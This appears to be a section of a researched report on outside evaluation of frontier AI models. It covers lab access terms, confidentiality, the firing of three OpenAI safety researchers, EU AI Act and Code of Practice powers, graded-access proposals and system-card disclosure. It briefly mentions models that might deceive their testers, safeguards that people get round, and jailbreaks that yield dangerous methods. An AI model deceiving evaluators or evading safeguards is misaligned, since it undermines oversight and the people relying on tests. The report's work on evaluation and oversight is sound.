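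Many of the precautions are meant to prevent everyday mistakes. METR warns staff not to put secrets in the names of calendar events, because screens outside meeting rooms display them. It also warns them not to confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because people can then work out by elimination which models it does have access to. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations.

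A lab's agreement not to store a tester's data (zero data retention) mostly protects the tester from the lab, but it can also make a leak harder to investigate. Anthropic could search 133 million old exchanges because it had kept the transcripts, which zero retention would have prevented. As a compromise, the tester could keep the logs and give them to the lab only if there is an incident.

On-site work protects documents and code that a lab doesn't want to send out. In summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring in a pilot at the company. Both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises", according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They still had deep access, including to internal code and some technical staff.

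But on-site testers depend on what the lab gives them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

A secure enclave is a part of a processor that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. It could protect both the lab and the evaluator. The lab could load its weights and the evaluator its secret questions, and both would see only the scores. Enclaves suit fixed tests better than red teaming, because red teamers need to read each answer before they decide what to try next.

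### Dangerous findings and commercial head starts

Labs don't usually need to withhold a model to guard against leaked jailbreaks or commercial head starts, the two risks that OpenAI's white paper gives as reasons for tight access.

A jailbreak is most dangerous before the lab fixes it, so testers can report it privately and publish later. But some findings stay dangerous after a fix. If a model gives a biologist a workable method for making a pathogen more dangerous, the method will still work after the lab blocks the prompt. The lab should therefore limit such tests to people who need to see the answers, and keep the transcripts away from testers working on other subjects, such as fraud.

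Early access can give a tester a commercial head start that lasts until the model is released. For example, a tester who runs a legal software company could learn in March that a model due in May can review contracts reliably, and begin redesigning the company's product two months before competitors. The lab could instead recruit a lawyer with no such business, or require the tester not to work on related products until release. Evaluators can also set their own rules. METR warns its staff against betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge.

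### Who controls the report

According to the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, testers need written approval to publish anything from their work and may use that work only for non-commercial purposes. The terms of the contract are also confidential.

Outputs of unreleased models are confidential, and a model counts as unreleased if it isn't public when the tester wants to publish. This rule applies separately to each version and snapshot. Suppose a tester finds one flaw in a helpful-only checkpoint and another in the release candidate, and the lab then releases the candidate unchanged. The second flaw now concerns a public model, but the first may remain confidential because the lab never releases the helpful-only version.

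The terms in another excerpt end most confidentiality obligations after two years but protect trade secrets for as long as they remain secret. They also exempt results obtained from the public version of the model in non-commercial research. Two years is a long time to keep a safety finding confidential, since the lab may have replaced the model several times by then.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both are legitimate reasons to comment on a draft, but a right of approval also lets the lab block a conclusion it considers inaccurate. A right to redact specific secrets would protect confidentiality without giving the lab that power.

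Editorial control over embedded evaluators' publications became a public dispute in October 2026. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as of 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control. A month earlier, Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

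Anthropic replied that Reuters' report didn't accurately describe all of the company's discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. Soon afterwards it announced three access tiers, the lowest of which includes that right, so Reuters' account was at least partly correct.

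OpenAI told Reuters that it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. But The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions in the summer pilot. OpenAI received their full 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary.

The terms have since improved for at least one evaluator. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI gives up very little by agreeing, since Apollo can say that it didn't see something without revealing what it was. Readers most need to know these conditions and limits when redactions are heavy, as they were in METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

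### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, he had argued internally that METR wouldn't get enough access, while OpenAI's vice president of research and safety wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

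On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, whom METR had contracted for the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

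Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

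Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, but says he had permission to talk to him and had removed company secrets.

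Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had been given the access for recruiting, had asked OpenAI to remove it, and reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also says the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*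 reports that OpenAI described misconduct beyond sharing information with an outside firm.

Public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers mishandled. All three deny being the source of the leak, as does Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired. Both accounts could be partly true, since Korbak could have been doing his job by talking to METR's team and still have broken a rule by using Signal. But he and his colleagues say OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the policies as clear.

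The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR. OpenAI instead named METR as one of its embedded assessors in November, though with a narrower scope than METR had proposed. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. If so, evaluators will find it harder to learn things that aren't in any document, such as which test results the staff distrust. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing rules on which channels and topics are allowed, as the three requested.

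### What a lab can take back

Labs can reverse some leaks much more easily than others. In deciding what to withhold from red teams, they should give more weight to how hard a leak would be to reverse than to how secret the material is.

| Material | If it leaks | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| API access to an unreleased or helpful-only model | The lab can revoke the key, though not undo any harm | Grant it to a few vetted testers and watch for unusual use |
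| A new jailbreak | The lab can usually fix it | Share it with other testers and delay publication |
| Training records and reward details | Competitors keep what they learn | Let evaluators read them on site |
| Weights | Nobody can recall the copies | Let testers run experiments on the lab's servers, without copying |
| Methods for making a weapon | Nobody can recall the information | Withhold them from anyone whose test doesn't need them |

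Architecture is the hardest case, because evaluators may need to know about it and a competitor could keep using a leaked design. But much of what evaluators need is narrower than the full design. To decide how far to trust a chain of thought, for example, an evaluator mainly needs to know how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down, and whether that has increased since the last model. The lab could tell all its evaluators this and let one of them check it against the design on site.

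## Rules, standards and surveys of what labs disclose

Almost all the access described so far depended on a lab's agreement. In the EU, a regulator can now demand access without that agreement, but only in certain circumstances. The European rules leave labs much more discretion over ordinary tests before release.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 92*, an online copy of that part of the Act, gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office can check whether a company complies with the Act, if the information it has already requested isn't enough. It can also investigate systemic risks, meaning the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, although an alert isn't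 required.

The AI Office has this power as a fallback. It doesn't have to evaluate every model before release, and giving outside testers poor access doesn't by itself trigger an evaluation.

Once the European Commission decides to evaluate a model, the Act lets it request access through APIs, source code and other "appropriate technical means and tools". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July and now in force, specifies that the Commission can demand the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and permission to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission can also demand every level of access that the company gives its own employees. By comparison, METR's embedded team at Anthropic doesn't see model architecture by default.

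The company also has to remove technical obstacles that would materially impede the evaluation. For example, if the Commission needs to send 50,000 prompts and the company normally limits each account to 200 an hour, the test would take more than ten days of continuous use. The Commission could specify a higher rate in its request.

The regulation's list of examples doesn't mention training data. The Commission could probably still get it, since employee-level access may include training records, and the Act separately lets the AI Office demand information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls that power the foundation of enforcement, because the office can't judge whether companies meet their obligations without knowing how they trained their models. Companies that give incomplete or misleading answers face fines. But access for an evaluation must be appropriate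 to the evaluation's purpose, so a lab could object if the Commission demanded its entire training set to test a classifier.

The Commission can also require a company to switch off logging of the Commission's activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. The company then can't collect the test questions and train on them. It also can't use those logs to investigate a leak, so the evaluators have good reason to keep their own.

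Independent experts can do the work for the Commission. In judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with the company or other AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but the rule is awkward because the organisations that know frontier labs best usually work with them under some kind of agreement. METR, for example, works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and has a small technical-assistance contract with the AI Office. The company can object to the Commission's choice but can't veto it.

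A company that refuses access can face a fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market while it investigates, if it has initial evidence that the company broke the rules.

The public may still learn little. The experts must keep what they see confidential, and the Commission generally can't disclose business secrets that it obtains for enforcement proceedings. A Commission evaluation could therefore have the same weakness as METR's November assessment of Anthropic, whose readers didn't see the best evidence available to the evaluators.

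### What the Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more relevant to routine testing. Companies can sign it to show how they comply with the EU AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to companies whose models pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, puts the number of such companies at 5 to 15 worldwide.

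When a lab evaluates its own model, Appendix 3.2 requires it to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimise the risk that its testers underestimate the model or that the model deceives them. The elicitation should also match what likely misusers could do. The appendix's examples of elicitation include more computation for each answer, better tools, and fine-tuning. Under Appendix 3.3, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, labs must check whether their safeguards work as planned and whether people can get round them.

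Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams should receive materials including the model specification (a description of how the lab wants the model to behave), the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results, where these are appropriate for the risk and the method. At least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues apply the appendix to outside evaluators too.

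A lab may therefore have to give its evaluators training data, but much depends on the meaning of "appropriate". A lab could reasonably argue that someone testing account bans doesn't need the data. It could argue the same, less reasonably, about someone testing for hidden loyalties, and the evaluator would then have to persuade the lab or a regulator otherwise.

The Code also requires labs to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A lab is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

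The "similarly safe" exemption makes sense for a minor update. But the comparison relies partly on benchmark scores, and changing two settings in the harness almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. A lab should therefore have to test both models in the same way. It should also compare each new model with one that outsiders actually tested. Otherwise, five releases that each score 3 points higher than the last on a hacking test could produce a 15-point rise without any outside evaluation.

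The other exemption, which applies when no evaluator is available, gives labs a slightly perverse incentive to offer unattractive terms. A lab that offers two days of access and insists on approving the report may find no good evaluator willing to do the work. Regulators should ask what terms the lab offered before they accept that nobody was available.

The Code's clearest rule on model versions, Measure 3.5, applies after release. It requires a lab to give outside evaluators the versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their chains of thought, so that the evaluators can keep monitoring the model's risks. Charnock and colleagues infer that labs probably have to provide the same versions for full assessments before release, because the security risks and costs are similar. That similarity is a good reason to provide them, but Measure 3.5 is about monitoring, and a lab's lawyers could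 read the Code more narrowly.

According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, labs have to document outside evaluations in a model report, submit it before release and update it as the risks change. This should make it harder for labs to hide a test that went badly from regulators, even if they leave it out of the public system card.

### The White House Accord

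President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

The commitment to external auditors is new for some of these companies, but it doesn't settle what the auditors may see. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can access, which risks they investigate and what information reaches the public. A company that gives its auditor the weights and training records could say it had an external auditor, and so could one that provides a finished product and a summary of internal tests.

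Industry guidance leaves similar discretion. The Frontier Model Forum's members are firms that develop frontier models. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes a process in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, with outsiders supplementing either stage "where appropriate". The Code of Practice, by contrast, requires signatories to involve outsiders unless they qualify for an exemption.

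### Proposals for graded access

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard (2025) sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. METR, whose staff contributed to the standard, describes it as covering independence, access and transparency (*November 2025 progress report*, 2025). The standard's basic rule is that evaluators need enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing. According to Charnock and colleagues, it also recommends giving evaluators the lab's own test results and known vulnerabilities where relevant, and fine-tuning access if users can fine-tune the model.

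Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At AAL-1, which they considered the peak of practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information and extends the audit to the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues also propose that every frontier developer start at AAL-1 and that the leading companies aim for AAL-2 soon.

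Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, AL1, AL2 and AL3. They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with significantly greater capabilities, and AL3 when capabilities jump or the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

| Proposal | Version | Internals | Training information | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Enough access for the characteristics under test | Fine-tuning, if users have it | The training process and data, where relevant | Has requirements on transparency |
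| AALs | Released and internal systems, depending on the audit | In proportion to the audit's scope and level | Training processes and use of compute, on the same basis | Public summary or redacted report; full report for the board, executives and sometimes regulators |
| AL1 | Checkpoints and helpful-only versions; evaluators can switch classifiers off | None, but includes the chain of thought | Excluded topics, dual-use topics, and subjects covered in fine-tuning and safety training | Not part of the scale |
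| AL2 | As AL1 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities and classifier responses | As AL1 | Not part of the scale |
| AL3 | As AL1 | Full access to activations, gradients and classifiers | Detailed breakdown of the datasets and how the lab selected them | Not part of the scale |

The move from AL1 to AL2 can save evaluators a lot of time. Suppose the first word of a model's answer shows whether it will comply with a harmful request, and it complies 1% of the time. A black-box tester who samples n answers gets an estimate with a standard error of

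√(0.01 × 0.99 / n)

The tester needs 9,900 answers to reduce that error to 0.1 percentage points. A tester who can see token probabilities can read the 1% from a single query. But this works only when one word determines the answer, and it doesn't help judge whether a long set of laboratory instructions is correct.

AL2 adds nothing on training data because Charnock and colleagues chose the level to match the most advanced existing practice. It therefore reflects what labs were already willing to provide, which may not be what evaluators need. It is also partly out of date, since OpenAI later agreed to let Apollo Research see relevant datasets.

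The AL scale doesn't cover publication either. An evaluator could have full AL3 access under a contract that forbids publishing anything. The AALs deal with this better, because the auditors would send the complete report to the company's board even if the public got a redacted one. Outsiders still couldn't check the evidence, but the board would know what the company had removed.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For example, if a lab replaces a classifier the day after an audit, the public record should show that the audit's conclusion about the old classifier no longer applies. Otherwise, a mandatory standard could encourage labs to get a certificate for one version and keep using that certificate for the next.

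These proposals aren't fully independent. Aidan Homewood and Stephen Casper worked on both the AALs and the access levels, and people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the AAL paper. Evaluators know best what obstructs their work, but they also benefit from rules that give them more access. The Frontier Model Forum has the opposite interest, and its report unsurprisingly leaves more to the developer.

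Governments have also started to publish guidance. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published best practices for third-party evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The network has ten members, including the EU, the UK and the US. Such guidance can make evaluations more consistent, but labs can still refuse to hand over a checkpoint.

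Labs could come under pressure to meet a standard even without a new law on access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, and recommend a body to supervise the auditors. A lab that wanted a large government contract would then have a financial reason to accept an audit.

### The terms METR works under

In October 2026, METR went further than these scales and proposed that labs ideally give evaluators the same access as an employee. According to Tom's Guide, it wants evaluators who investigate incidents to examine transcripts, interview staff and study the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. The terms METR gets vary by project, and Anthropic's embedded scheme comes closer to the proposal than OpenAI's.

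Publication terms also vary. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation, but METR approved the final version. This is much better than giving the lab final approval, though readers still can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed. METR could publish a list of the changes that affected its conclusions.

METR did this evaluation without payment. It is funded mainly by donations, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its list of updates. An evaluator with that much independent funding can refuse bad terms, whereas one that relies on a lab's fees may not be able to.

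Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the embedded evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. That seems right. Accenture may do careful work, but it has more to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic than the fee for one evaluation.

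### What system cards disclose

Standards for access help the public only if labs report what access they gave. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures with the Code's rule on elicitation. It covers one model from each developer, all released in 2025, such as GPT-5 and Llama 4. It examines how hard labs tried to bring out a model's capabilities, but doesn't count how many labs said which version outsiders tested or how long the testers had.

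Details of elicitation can change a score a lot. One entry in the comparison mentions "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If a model has an independent 30% chance of solving a task each time, it scores 30% with one attempt, but

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

with five. Two labs could therefore publish very different scores for equally capable models, and readers would need to know the number of attempts to compare them.

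Three system cards show what labs can disclose about outside tests, though not how often labs do so. Anthropic disclosed that the outside test of Claude Opus 4 used an early snapshot. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it disclosed how much time was allowed, which Charnock and colleagues report as less than a week. OpenAI described the access given to the firms that attacked GPT-6 Astra's safeguards.

The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, under a working week, is especially useful because readers can compare it with the Code's 20 business days. Three people working eight hours a day would have 480 person-hours in the Code's period and fewer than 120 in the shorter one. Without the figure, a reader might assume that the evaluators had enough time to redesign a test that failed.

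A proper survey would need to count each outside test separately. Suppose a card covers six outside evaluators but gives the testing time for only one. A survey that records only whether the card mentions time would mark it "yes", although readers can interpret just one of the six tests. The survey should also distinguish a full version identifier from a phrase such as "an early version", which tells readers that the tested model was different but not how different.

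Labs could make such a survey easy by reporting in a common format. METR staff contributed to one called STREAM, which sets out what companies should publish to show that their evaluations were rigorous. As of November 2025, it covered only chemical and biological weapons, so a lab that followed it might report its biology tests in detail but say much less about a hacking test in the same system card.
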